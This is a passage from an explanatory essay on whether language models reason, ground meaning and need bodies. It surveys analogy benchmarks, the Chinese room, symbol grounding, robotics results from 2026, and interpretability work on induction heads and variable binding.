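| GPT-3.5 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 48.0 |
| GPT-4 | 81.0 | 79.2 | 47.7 |

Unfamiliar symbols hardly affected performance here, but moving the blank away from the end did. A model trained to continue text has an advantage when the missing item comes last, whereas someone who has understood the pattern should be able to fill any gap.

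Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, had already replied to the earlier alphabet tests. They argued that the models' problem was counting. To find what follows a letter in a scrambled alphabet, a model must locate that letter's place in a list, and language models were known to be bad at this. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run programs, it used the programs to find the letters' positions and did about as well as people. It also made similar mistakes, 46% of which followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39% of people's mistakes in Lewis and Mitchell's earlier study.

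Counting was probably part of the problem, but the version of GPT-4 with programs also usually wrote out its reasoning before answering, whereas the researchers had told the ordinary version to give only its answer. Either difference could have helped. Counting also does not obviously explain the later results with the moved blank.

Other tests with newer models gave mixed results. *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) used simple letter-string analogies in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a list of symbols. Children aged seven to nine carried the rules over to the unfamiliar lists, but four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, did not do so reliably. The review *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) describes a task that required applying a relation between the meanings of words to meaningless strings. Claude 3 did as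 well as people, but GPT-4 and a large Llama model did worse.

All these models are now old, and most of the tests allowed them little or no reasoning. *I-RAVEN-X* (2025) found that reasoning models coped better than ordinary ones with longer patterns and wider ranges of values, but still had trouble when the test made the features of each item uncertain. That result bears on Hofstadter's theory because he thought that making an analogy is mostly a matter of deciding how to describe a situation. Visual tests such as the ARC puzzles leave more of the description to the solver than letter strings and number grids, which are already divided into parts.

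Hofstadter and Mitchell now interpret the success of language models differently. Hofstadter came to believe that the models' behaviour amounts to thinking. In the Quanta Magazine podcast episode *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell argued that AI is an "alien intelligence" that works by non-human means, and that researchers still lack adequate ways to measure it. She wants them to borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, because those psychologists also can't assume that their subjects solve problems the way an adult would.

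## Can a system trained on text know what its words refer to?

In 2018, Hofstadter repeated an old objection to AI when he complained that Google Translate processed text without understanding it. A program can learn from text that "coconut" often appears near "palm" and "milk", but those are only more words, and the program has never encountered a coconut. Symbol grounding is the connection between a symbol and what it refers to, beyond its links to other symbols.

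Some critics predicted that a system trained only on text would fail at tasks such as arithmetic or explaining how to build something. Those predictions have mostly been wrong. But good performance may never settle the separate question of whether such a system's words mean anything apart from what people read into them.

### The Chinese room

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. Suppose a man in a story orders a hamburger at a restaurant, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Readers infer that he didn't eat it, even without being told. Schank's programs could make such inferences from stored information about restaurants, and some AI researchers thought that the programs literally understood the stories.

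In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagined doing a computer program's work himself. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and English rules for choosing which characters to hand back. He doesn't know that the batches contain a story and some questions, or that the characters he hands back are the answers. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer doesn't understand Chinese just by following such rules.

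Critics replied that the man is only part of a system that includes the rules and his notes, and that the whole system understands. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know that the story was about hamburgers. But people are unaware of much that their brains do, such as working out the grammar of a sentence, so his ignorance doesn't prove that nothing in him understands Chinese.

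Searle assumed from the start that the answers were perfect, so his argument doesn't predict that a machine will fail at anything.

### A dictionary with no way out

In *The symbol grounding problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how a machine's symbols could have a meaning of their own, rather than only the meaning people give them when they read them. The problem is like trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each string of characters you look up leads to more characters, and you never discover what any of them stands for. A learner with no first language is even worse off, having no other words to match the characters with.

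Harnad's solution was to connect some of the symbols to the senses. People can judge how alike two horses look, and they can recognise both as horses. He proposed that they judge likeness using iconic representations, which preserve the pattern an object makes on the senses, and recognise horses using categorical representations, which keep only the features that distinguish horses from other things. The word "horse" then becomes a name for that category. A learner that has grounded "horse" and "stripes" in this way can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes" and recognise the first zebra it sees.

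He expected that neural networks would learn the categories and that symbols would be used to combine them. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains that he thought symbols alone refer to nothing, while a network alone can connect names to objects but can't combine those names. Fodor and Pylyshyn had made a similar complaint about networks two years earlier.

*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) examines how many words a learner must ground before a dictionary can supply the rest. In a finite dictionary that defines every word it uses, following definitions from word to word eventually leads back to a word already looked up. If "good" means "not bad" and "bad" means "not good", a learner who knows neither word is stuck, but one who knows "good" and "not" can work out "bad". The learner therefore needs to know at least one word from every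 such circle, and can then work out the others in turn.

Harnad's argument concerns meaning, not performance. It leaves open how well a program with ungrounded symbols could talk about zebras.

### The octopus test

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller predicted failures in systems trained on text. They defined form as the marks and sounds of language, and meaning as the relation between a form and what a speaker uses it to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. Training text contains only form, so they argued that a system trained to predict text has no way to learn meaning, however much text it gets.

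In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the castaways, pretending to be the other.

Small talk goes well. Then the castaway sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it can only send something like "Cool idea, great job!" Finally, an angry bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would fail here, because a useful answer requires connecting words to real things.

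They tried the bear problem on GPT-2. One answer was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals", and its answers included five, six, seven and ten. They argued that such sums were beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text. For the same reason, they expected that a model trained only on the code of Java programs could not work out what a program would do when run.

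The prediction about arithmetic failed the same year, when OpenAI released GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text but could add two-digit numbers almost without error. The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière observed in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that language models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult.

Bender and Koller allowed the octopus to listen for as long as it liked, so the fact that GPT-3 had read about far more than two castaways would discuss doesn't answer their argument. They thought the octopus would still have to memorise infinitely many replies, because people always have new things to say. But a network that can recombine what it has learned doesn't need to memorise every reply.

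Bender and Koller had a better defence for some later models. They accepted that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with images, or from examples that people had labelled to show how one text relates to another. Current chatbots get much more than plain text, so their success doesn't refute the argument. GPT-3's sums are harder to reconcile with it. Bender and Koller had considered that Java code might include tests showing the correct output for a given input. They replied that a learner could use these tests only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them, but nobody had equipped GPT-3 to recognise sums.

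Bender and Koller's claim that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from a set of objects is easier to defend. A system with no sensory input can't do this without help, though it might be able to describe a coconut and explain how to open one.

Bender and Koller also discussed programs that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, without any example translations. They granted that high accuracy would seem to contradict their conclusion, but suggested that it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If every success can be reinterpreted in this way, their claim about meaning no longer makes predictions about behaviour.

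### Five kinds of grounding

Language models work with vectors instead of symbols, so Coelho Mollo and Millière renamed Harnad's question the vector grounding problem. They found that researchers were using "grounding" in five senses.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Actual dogs |
| Sensorimotor | The same mind's representations of how dogs look, sound and feel |
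| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation means by "dog" |
| Epistemic | Stored facts about dogs |

They argued that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds connect one representation to another. The same objection applies to Harnad's proposal. Connecting the word "dog" to a mental image of a dog doesn't explain what makes the image an image of dogs. Harnad could answer that the image comes from seeing dogs and helps the learner recognise them, but then contact with dogs is what grounds the word. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

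Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for a representation to refer to something. It must carry information about the thing, and evolution or learning must have given it the function of carrying that information. Smoke carries information about fire but has no such function, so smoke without fire isn't a mistake. Some neurons in the visual cortex evolved to signal edges, so when one fires with no edge present, it misrepresents the scene.

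By this standard, a system needs more than a camera to know what its words refer to. They imagine brain implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network trained to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would have rich sensory representations, but it would still be predicting records of other people's contact with the world, much as a language model does.

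### Borrowing reference from other people

Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can talk about it because they learned the word through a chain of speakers that includes people who have handled it. Coelho Mollo and Millière argued that a language model is another link in this chain. Its training text comes from people who see dogs and handle uranium, so the text carries information about both.

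The comparison is imperfect because someone who learns about uranium from a book already knows words such as "metal" and "heavy" from experience, while a language model trained only on text learns every word from other people's writing. In a later post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière called this a substantial difference from living things. A photocopier that copies a page about uranium is also connected to uranium through the page's author, so that connection can't be enough by itself.

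In "Language Writ Large", a 2024 essay in the form of a dialogue with ChatGPT, Harnad maintained that ChatGPT doesn't understand what it says, but admitted that its abilities had surprised him and that nobody could fully explain them. He suggested that its verbal grounding depends on the sensory grounding of the people who wrote the text it learned from. He also suspected that very large collections of sentences partly resemble the things they describe.

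### Colours and compass points

The idea that relations among words mirror relations in the world is easier to test. Red is more like orange than like green, and people use the words accordingly. A model that learns how people use colour words might therefore learn how colours are related without seeing any.

Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested this in 2022. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, the researchers gave language models a few colour names with their codes, which specify amounts of red, green and blue. Pure red, for example, is 255, 0, 0. The models then had to produce codes for other colours. GPT-3, the largest model tested, did well. But web pages often list colours with their codes, so GPT-3 might have memorised some of the codes.

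Memory is a less likely explanation for the results with directions. Patel and Pavlick built small grids out of text characters, in which the position of one character illustrated a word such as "left" or "northeast". After seeing some grids with their labels, GPT-3 could label new grids, even for directions missing from the examples. It could also do this when the researchers rotated the grids, so that the words no longer had their usual directions. Smaller models could not generalize this way.

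These results show that a model can learn relations from text, but relations alone don't determine what words refer to. Suppose "north" meant east, "east" meant south, "south" meant west and "west" meant north. "North" and "south" would still name opposite directions, and "east" would still come next clockwise after "north". So the relations among the four words don't determine which direction "north" refers to. Text also connects "north" with "cold" and "polar bears", but those are words too, which leaves the question of what connects the whole network of words to this world.

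GPT-3 could apply the rotated directions because the researchers had given it examples that established which direction was which. Language models can also be connected to pictures. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite a comparison of 12 language models trained only on text with 14 networks trained only on images. A simple linear mapping could accurately convert the representations of one kind into those of the other, and larger models matched more closely. In another study, such a mapping from an image network to a language model was often enough for the language model to caption pictures accurately. A few connections to the world may therefore ground a large vocabulary, much as Harnad proposed, but people supplied the connections in these experiments.

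### Being wrong about the world

Predicting text well means matching what people write, even when it is false. If many writers wrongly call Sydney the capital of Australia, "Sydney" is a good prediction in sentences like theirs. But developers usually train a model further by having people rank its answers, partly for truthfulness, and rewarding it for the kind of answers those people prefer, so the model is now rewarded for answering "Canberra" because Canberra is the capital.

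Coelho Mollo and Millière argued that this training can meet their second condition. It keeps internal states that help the model give true answers, so those states gain the function of carrying information about the world, and the model can misrepresent the world. They also suggested, more tentatively, that text prediction alone might be enough in narrow domains such as board games.

Raters can reward only what they believe, so training might favour states that carry information about what people find convincing. What raters believe about Canberra is true, so the model's behaviour in that case doesn't show whether its states are about the truth or about what people believe.

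In a comment on the blog post, Wojciech Kryszak pointed out that engineers also tune the internal states of a simple controller, such as one that keeps a machine at a steady speed, so that the controller behaves successfully. If that is enough for reference, the controller's states refer to things too. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, because they don't claim that a system whose states refer to things must understand them or have a mind. Their theory therefore doesn't answer Searle, who was asking about understanding.

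### Smell, touch and movement

Even if a model's words refer to things, its concepts may differ from those of someone who has smelled a flower. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,400 English words with ratings from four models available in 2023. Seven scales covered general qualities, such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete a word is. Six covered the senses, including sensations inside the body, and five covered movements of different body parts. For instance, participants rated how much they experienced "flower" by smelling or by moving their torso.

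The models at first replied that they had no body, so the researchers instead asked how much "human beings" experience each thing. The table shows the number of scales with no clear evidence that a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another.

| Model | Trained on images | General qualities (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
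| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4 did much better than the others. Its ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for hand and arm movements.

Xu and colleagues think that training on images helped. The more closely a scale was related to vision, the more GPT-4 tended to improve over GPT-3.5, and this relation accounted for about 70% of the variation in its gains. For Gemini and PaLM, the figure was 26%. But GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways. It nearly closed the gap with people on taste, and images are unlikely to explain that improvement because people's ratings of taste and vision are almost unrelated. Gemini was also trained on images, but it didn't reach the human level of agreement on any of the senses.

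Other evidence suggests that text can teach a good deal about what people perceive through their senses. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born blind had concepts of colour similar to those of sighted people, though blind people have other senses to draw on. Qiu (2025) reports that models trained only to predict text can develop human-like concepts, and that these models' representations resemble patterns of human brain activity. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Multimodal LLMs Can Develop Human-like Object Concept Representations* (2025), models trained on images as well as text also form human-like concepts of objects.

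Ratings may make models look more human than they are. In another experiment, models had to produce words freely, and no model's responses correlated with people's above 0.37, compared with more than 0.9 between groups of people. The models came closer to people when asked for ratings, and larger models came closer than smaller ones. Models seem to have learned more about the role of the senses in people's concepts than they use when they aren't asked about it.

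The ratings test what a model knows about human experience, not whether it has such experience. A model that cannot smell could still learn that people experience flowers by smelling them. Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the especially poor results on movement. People may seldom write about what their bodies are doing, or concepts of movement may depend more on having a body. They note that damage to the brain's motor areas makes it harder for people to process action words, which supports the second explanation in people's case. For a model, though, fuller descriptions of movement might be enough to raise the score.

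## Does intelligence need a body?

A language model can explain how to carry a full cup without ever having held one. Several critics of AI believed that thinking grows out of sensing, moving and handling things, so a machine that had never done these could not really think. If they were right, no amount of computing power would make a machine without a body intelligent.

Language models have since learned to reason without bodies of their own, but learning to reason has made machines only a little better at movement. In November 2026, models that could prove theorems could almost never put a dish in a dishwasher.

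### Skills that nobody can write down

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that everyday skills don't consist of rules, so programmers can't give them to a machine by writing rules. Riding a bicycle, an example from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, illustrates the problem. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left stays up by turning left, and physics gives the turn needed:

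sharpness of turn = g × tan(angle of lean) ÷ speed²,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At twice the speed, the same lean needs a turn only a quarter as sharp. Few cyclists know this formula, and memorizing it would not keep a beginner upright.

Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later described how people learn to drive. Beginners follow rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed, but experienced drivers go by the sound and feel of the car instead. A programmer who asks experts for their rules may therefore get only the ones they used as beginners.

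This is a good argument against programs made of hand-written rules, but a neural network learns from examples. Dreyfus also argued that the body determines what matters to a person. A chair is something to sit on because people get tired and their knees bend, and a program without a body would need an endless list of such facts. In 1988 he and his brother were more hopeful about neural networks, but they thought a network could generalize as people do only if it had a humanlike body and human needs. Language models have weakened that argument, because they can suggest what to sit on in a room without chairs using what they learned about bodies from human writing.

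### Brooks's layered robots

Rodney Brooks, the MIT roboticist, objected to how most robots of the 1980s worked. They used their sensors to build a detailed internal model of the room, planned a route through the model and only then moved. If someone moved a chair in the meantime, the plan was out of date.

Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence without representation*, proposed building a robot in layers, each of which "connects perception to action directly". His robot Allen had three:

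1. **Avoid things.** Sonar measures the distance to nearby objects. The program treats each object as pushing the robot away, with a force that falls with the square of the distance, so an object one metre away pushes four times as hard as one two metres away. The robot moves in the direction of the combined push, and stops if something is right in front of it.
2. **Wander.** About every ten seconds, this layer picks a random direction. It combines that direction with the pushes from obstacles and sends the result to the wheels in place of the first layer's command.
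3. **Explore.** This layer picks a distant place and replaces the random direction with one that leads there. It tracks the robot's movements so that it can correct the course after a detour around an obstacle.

Brooks got each layer of his robot Allen's control system working before he added the next. Allen could cross a busy room without a map or any symbol for "chair", because it checked the room itself instead of a stored description.

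Critics took Brooks to mean that a robot should have no representations at all. A later history of the idea, also titled *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his reply that he rejected only AI's traditional kinds of representation and explicit goals. He accepted "partial models of the world".

Even so, Brooks contradicted other critics of AI. Fodor and Marcus thought that a mind must manipulate symbols, while Brooks hoped to reach human-level intelligence by adding layers to robots that used no symbols. Symbols might handle deliberate thought while layers like Allen's handle reflexes, but that compromise would give up Brooks's larger claim that even human-level intelligence doesn't need symbols. The critics agreed that computing power was not enough, but they gave incompatible accounts of what else was needed.

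Brooks's approach worked well for simple robots, and he co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. The approach worked less well for harder jobs. Herbert, a robot from his laboratory, could find drink cans in offices and pick them up, but there is no record that it ever completed the whole task without a fault. Upper layers interfered with lower ones, so even a small change could force engineers to redesign the whole controller.

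### Concepts from bodily experience

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that bodily experience also shapes abstract concepts. In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), they pointed out that English speakers talk about amounts as if they were heights, as when prices rise or fall. They traced this to experiences such as adding water to a glass and seeing the level go up. In later work they argued that abstract reasoning in general depends on such connections to bodily experience.

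A language model can use "prices rose" correctly without ever having seen water rise in a glass, because the metaphor is already in its training text. Lakoff and Johnson may still be right about how people acquired the concept. Their theory is about human minds, and it rules out intelligent machines without bodies only if each new learner has to repeat the physical experience that the concept came from.

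People can sometimes understand a movement without being able to make it themselves. In 2016 the psychologists Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza reported that people born without fully developed arms could understand and predict other people's arm movements as accurately as other people could.

### Moravec's paradox

Moravec, who forecast machine intelligence from computing power, agreed with Brooks that bodily skill was the hard part. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This observation is now called Moravec's paradox.

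His explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been sensing and moving for about a billion years, so natural selection has had time to refine the parts of the brain that do it. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. People find seeing easy because highly developed parts of the brain do it outside their awareness, and they find arithmetic hard because their brains are bad at it, even though it takes little calculation.

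Moravec saw this as a reason to trust forecasts from computing power. He thought a slow computer could play checkers, but a robot needed a vastly faster one to see.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has objected that Moravec's paradox describes what AI researchers choose to work on. They take little interest in tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so the pattern looks like a general rule.

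The age of a skill has also proved a poor guide to its difficulty. Recognizing faces is ancient, yet neural networks became very good at it in the 2010s. Running is ancient too. According to 虎嗅网's *具身智能等不来自己的“ChatGPT时刻* (2026), an analysis of the robot industry, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree ran 100 metres in 12.41 seconds in August 2026. That is faster than most people can run, though the robot came last in its heat. Language is much younger than the use of hands, but machines mastered it first.

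The amount of training material may be a better guide. People have written trillions of words but have left no comparable record of how hard their fingers press on a wet plate. Developers now train robot software on videos of people and in simulations, but 虎嗅网 points out that they still have to calibrate and test it on real machines.

### Pinker's forecast about jobs

In *The Language Instinct* (1994), Pinker concluded that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". He therefore expected machines to threaten the jobs of stock analysts, petrochemical engineers and parole board members, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks would be safe for decades. Thirty-two years later, his forecast looks right for three of the four best-known examples.

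Stock analysts mostly read reports, calculate and write, and language models can do much of all three. The forecast was right about which tasks machines would learn, but that doesn't mean firms have replaced their analysts.

Gardeners work on uneven ground with plants that differ in shape and strength. Robots can mow a lawn, but no robot does all of a gardener's work.

**Cooks** are also still hard to replace. Robots can do some steps, such as serving food with tongs, but running a busy kitchen takes many kinds of handling in quick succession.

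Receptionists are the exception. Pinker listed answering a question, lifting a pencil and walking across a room as skills that are easy for a child but hard for a machine. Language models can now answer callers' questions and book appointments. A receptionist may also sign for parcels and show visitors around, but the need for conversation no longer makes the job hard to automate. Pinker can still say that the job was safe for almost three decades.

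He had treated conversation and movement as the same kind of problem. Machines learned to converse by training on text, but that training did not enable them to use robotic hands.

### What robots could do in late 2026

Google DeepMind released a new robot model on 10 November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) called it the company's most capable vision-language-action model. Such a model turns camera images and an instruction into movements.

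In a trial at Mercedes-Benz factories in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers in the order the production line needed them. It succeeded 96% of the time, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report. One model tracked the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. Google did not publish the number of attempts or how long they took.

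How reliable the robot is depends on whether the 96% success rate applies to single brackets or full containers. If it applies to single brackets and mistakes are independent, the robot would fill a container of 20 brackets without a mistake only 44% of the time (0.96²⁰), rather than 96%.

Google also tested the model on more than 200 other tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives these success rates:

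| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |

Progress is fast, but the model still fails at sweeping almost half the time. Fine work with fingers is also difficult. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that, in July 2026, Google's previous robot model succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. Screwing a bulb in is probably harder because the robot first has to line it up with the thread.

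Robots also do worse in unfamiliar surroundings. The best robot models score at least 97% on standard tests with fixed scenes, according to 虎嗅网, but one leading model succeeded in only 53.9% of tasks in RoboCasa, a set of varied simulated kitchens. The tests differ in more than scenery, so harder tasks may explain some of the drop. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, expects robots to carry out about 80% of spoken or written requests in 80% of unfamiliar places in two to three years at the earliest and five to ten at the latest.

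### Giving a language model a body

Factory robots use models trained for movement. Researchers have also put ordinary language models in control of robots to find out how much physical skill comes with general reasoning.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test with a simulated humanoid that had 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, each model practised five times, kept the notes and code it wrote, and then tried the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

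OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came next with 43. Astra made no mistakes in playing tunes on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting parts onto carts. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. But in 90 attempts, the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack, and none of them got any laundry into the washing machine.

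A language model's success at controlling a robot depends heavily on how much of the movement another program handles. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested somewhat older models at Anthropic. When the models chose each motion of a simulated arm themselves, the best one completed 5.5% of kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. None could get a humanoid to stand up from the floor, even though the researchers paused the simulation while the model worked out each command. In real time, the humanoid would have needed about 83 commands a second, but the models took at least two and a half seconds to produce each one.

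The language models did much better when they supervised a vision-language-action model that could already move the arm. But that model generally did better without a supervisor, and the strongest language models helped only on tasks it could not do alone.

Another test separated reasoning from handling objects. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that in RoboColiseum, a simulated contest in October 2026, four leading language models beat specialised robot models at following instructions and spatial judgement. But all four did worse than the specialised model Paimon at tasks such as opening doors and pouring.

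In one task, a model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it so awkwardly that it could not lift it. When the researchers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. A single sentence corrected a mistake that Dreyfus might have taken as an example of missing know-how, so some of what these models lack is knowledge that people can put into words.

### The reverse of the expected order

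Brooks and Moravec both expected machines to follow roughly the order of evolution. Brooks pointed out that life took billions of years to produce animals that move and sense their surroundings well, and that language and expert knowledge followed quickly. He inferred that reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can move and sense well. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec predicted robots with the intelligence of a lizard by about 2010, then that of a mouse, a monkey and a human at intervals of about ten years.

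Evolution had to produce bodily skills before high-level reasoning because an animal that can't find food dies, however well it reasons. A language model doesn't need to find food, and its success shows that a machine can acquire high-level reasoning before it has the bodily skills of a small child.

It does not show that reasoning could have arisen in a world without bodies. People with bodies wrote the training text, and many recent models have also learned from images.

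Bodily skill depends partly on reasoning, since a robot has to understand an instruction and keep track of a long job. But reasoning did not supply the movements. The head of Apptronik, which built the robot in the Mercedes trial, said the robot's performance improved markedly after a few weeks of extra training (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*). A few weeks is very little time compared with a billion years of evolution, but the training was for one job, sorting metal brackets.

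## What structure do trained networks acquire for themselves?

A network can get an answer right by following a rule, taking a shortcut or recalling a similar example. Much of the argument about symbols depends on which of these it does, and researchers often can't tell from its answers alone. They can also look inside the network, because they can measure and change every number in it.

Researchers have found that training produces mechanisms for copying, binding and applying abstract patterns. These work much like parts of a symbolic program, but less exactly. Nobody programmed them, which counts against the claim that a machine needs such mechanisms from the start. Their existence also fits the critics' claim that abstract thought needs something like symbols. The evidence that networks acquire an accurate model of whatever produced their data is more mixed.

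### Reading a state and changing it

Suppose a language model is given the sentence "Ann lives in Paris." Researchers can test whether the model's internal states contain this fact by training a probe, a small program that predicts Ann's city from the numbers that make up those states. If the probe succeeds, the information is there in some form, but the probe may have done computation that the model never did. This is less likely with a linear probe, which only multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

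Even a linear probe can't show that a model uses the information the probe finds. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares four versions of a program that plans movements in a simulated pushing task. Linear probes recovered the state of the scene almost equally well from all four, but the versions' success rates ranged from 49% to 93%.

Researchers therefore also change the internal states. They might run the model on a text about Rome, copy the relevant numbers into its run on the text about Paris, and ask where Ann lives. If the model now answers "Rome", those numbers affect its answer. Researchers can also switch off part of a model to see whether it still works without that part, as they did when looking for specialised parts.

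### Induction heads

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each word or piece of a word in its input. Attention heads carry information from one list to another. For each word, a head computes three shorter lists, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current word's query with the keys of earlier words, then adds the values of the best matches to the current word's list. Training sets the weights that produce queries, keys and values, so it determines what each head matches and copies.

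Two heads in different layers can together continue a repeated pattern. Suppose the text is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat".

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information from each word to the next. The list for "sat" now records that the word before it was "cat".
2. An induction head then works on the second "cat". Its query matches words that came after "cat", so it copies "sat" and makes that word a more likely continuation.

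The same steps work for any word, including an invented one such as Marcus's "blicket".

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that induction heads play a major part in models' general ability to learn from examples in their input. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) supports this with a test on artificial sequences. Switching off the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to guessing, and severely damaged one with 3 billion. Switching off the same number of other heads did little harm.

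Induction heads form during training. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the training time they take to form in a simplified transformer grows with the square of the input's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time.

### Binding a colour to a shape

A model that reads about a green square and a blue circle has to remember which shape has which colour. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models add the same tag, a list of numbers, to "green" and "square", and a different tag to "blue" and "circle". To find the square's colour, a model retrieves the colour that shares the square's tag. Feng and Steinhardt confirmed this by changing the models' internal states, and could transplant tags from one task to another. They found the mechanism in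 every sufficiently large model in the two families they tested.

Smolensky needed multiplication for binding because he stored a whole sentence in one list of numbers. A transformer has a separate list for each word, so it can add a tag to each instead.

This kind of binding is less dependable than a computer's memory. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that the nine models it covers retrieve items partly by their position in the text. This works well near the beginning and end but becomes unreliable in the middle, where the models need other signals to find the right item.

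Smolensky's products also describe what goes on inside language models. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), McCoy, Soulos, Smolensky and colleagues closely approximated the internal states of seven models with combinations of roles and fillers. They then edited the states of one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS. After it read "The spy helped the clever poet", they could make it respond as if the spy were the clever one. When it was given the sum −2 + 3 × −4, changing the 3 to an 8 in its internal states shifted its answer from −14 to −34. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model responded as intended 90% of the time on average.

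McCoy and colleagues' results bear on Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint that "John-as-lover" and "John-as-beloved" might have no part in common. They fitted their approximation without certain pairings, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence, and it still predicted how most of the models represented those pairings. That would be impossible if a model had an unrelated representation for each pairing. But they had to propose the roles for each task themselves, so the method can test a guess about a model's structure but can't discover a structure nobody has thought of.

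### From words to variables and back

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave the language model Llama 3 70B a written version of the test that Marcus gave to infants. Each problem had two complete examples of an ABA or ABB pattern and a third with its last word missing. For example, the answer to "dog tree dog, cup sky cup, pen road" would be "pen". The words were random, so knowing which words usually go together didn't help. The model got 95% of the problems right.

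The researchers traced its answers to three groups of attention heads:

1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, compare the last word of each example with the words before it. At the second "cup", they match the first "cup" and copy mainly its position in the example, not the word itself. The result works as the variable A.
2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, take the variables at the ends of the complete examples. Both are A, so they predict that A comes next.
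3. **Retrieval heads**, in late layers, find the word that fills A in the unfinished example, "pen", and copy it.

To test this account, the researchers made pairs of problems whose examples ended in the same words but followed different patterns, such as "dog tree dog" and "tree dog dog". Copying the output of the early or middle heads from one problem to the other shifted the model towards the answer that fitted the other pattern. Since the last word was "dog" in both cases, the heads must have carried information about its role. Switching off the most influential heads in any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, whereas it took almost all of the least influential heads to have the same effect.

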